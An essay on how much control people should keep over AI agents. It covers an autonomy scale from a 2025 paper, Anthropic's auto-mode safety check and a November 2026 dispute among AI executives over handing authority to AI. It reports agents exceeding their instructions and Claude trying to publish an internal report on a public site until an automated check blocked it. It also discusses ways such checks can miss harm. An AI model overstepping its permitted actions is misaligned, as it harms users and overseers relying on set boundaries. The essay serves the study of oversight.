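In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research on agents and considered how giving up human control affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Their scale of agent autonomy starts with a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and rises through models that choose a path, choose a tool, or control a whole series of steps. The top level is a fully autonomous agent, which they define as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

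They conclude that nobody should develop such agents. An agent that can write any code might override the limits its developers set, and people might be unable to stop it. An agent given access to its owner's bank account for shopping could also empty the account. Steps that are safe individually could combine to cause harm that nobody had predicted. OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions, as ABC News reported in October 2026.

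They prefer "semi-autonomous" agents, over which people keep some control but don't have to approve every action. They call for reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on what it may do. The manager who gave the voucher agent no permission to send emails set such a boundary.

The main problem is deciding which agents count as fully autonomous. The paper's table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top of the scale, and coding agents do that routinely. The definition in the text is more useful because it also mentions constraints. On that reading, an agent that writes code inside a sealed test environment isn't fully autonomous unless it can remove the seal.

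Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over an AI system that could do these things. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although by their own analysis some benefits, such as helpfulness, grow as agents need less guidance. They review possible benefits and harms but don't measure them, so they can't show that the harms are always greater. Their case is strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic or permanent.

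Anthropic lets auto mode's check decide on routine actions but advises human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The check should never allow some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This keeps the decision with a person without relying on them to notice one bad prompt among hundreds.

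In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's work, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. A human reviewer used to approving uploads might have approved it.

But the advice on high-stakes changes is not binding, and it depends on users recognising which changes are high-stakes. In October 2026 Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, though the safety data it had published came from Claude Code. A check that detects a command to delete a database may be worse at detecting an unwise email to a customer, because the harm from an email depends more on what the people involved would have wanted.

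### The argument of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies took up a much larger version of the question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news outlet Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. On this view, if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

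The account of Anthropic's internal views relies on unnamed sources, but Mills also quotes public remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February, Amodei argued for turning decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the expectation of a handover as "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

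Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He believes that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

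Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. All of these executives sell systems that automate work, so their products are probably a better guide to their positions than the slogans.

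Amodei's main defence was that letting AI govern society is different from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction fits the February remark, since a car that brakes by itself doesn't govern anyone. But the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the reply did not address earlier remarks. The distinction is harder to apply to one of these, a 2024 essay in which Amodei suggested a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

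The distinction is also less clear in ordinary work. Ranking applicants is a task, but it decides who gets a job, and fixing the shop's tax code sets a rule for its customers. If thousands of companies delegate tasks like these to a few models, those models could end up setting many of the rules people live by without anyone having voted for it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, has a similar fear that people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" because they can't understand the systems that run finance, politics and science.

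### Where the sides agree, and where they don't

Few people think a person needs to make the final decision on routine work that is easy to test and undo. Hardly anyone would have a person approve each file that an agent reads. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.

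Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should govern society. Anthropic and its critics also agree that a person should review any action that could do serious, lasting damage to a live system. They disagree more about how useful a review is when the reviewer is tired, rushed or relying on the agent's account.

Amodei disagrees more sharply with Mitchell and colleagues about life-critical tasks. If an automated system makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, requiring a human decision could lead to deaths whenever someone wrongly overrules the system. Amodei would hand over many such tasks, while Mitchell and colleagues would keep some human control in case the system fails in a way that nobody tested. Whether a person should have the final decision depends partly on whether they can tell when to intervene, which may be possible for a doctor with an hour to decide but impossible for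 a driver with one second.

More accurate systems wouldn't end the disagreement over decisions about individuals, such as hiring or sentencing. People who mainly value consistency will welcome a system that applies the same rule to everyone, while those who think each applicant deserves a hearing will want a person to decide and may accept more mistakes as a result.

AI development is another unsettled case. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision when AI systems help to build their successors, because the systems' abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control. But Anthropic said Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. People could supervise that work by reading the code, by choosing the goals, or only by deciding whether to release the finished model, and AI companies have not agreed which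 of these is enough.

Judgement calls in everyday work get the least attention. The shop's rounding rule is not life-critical, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to oversee it, and nothing about it would trigger an automated safety check. Whether a person chooses the rule depends on the programmer's instructions, the agent's default settings, and whether anybody notices there is a choice.
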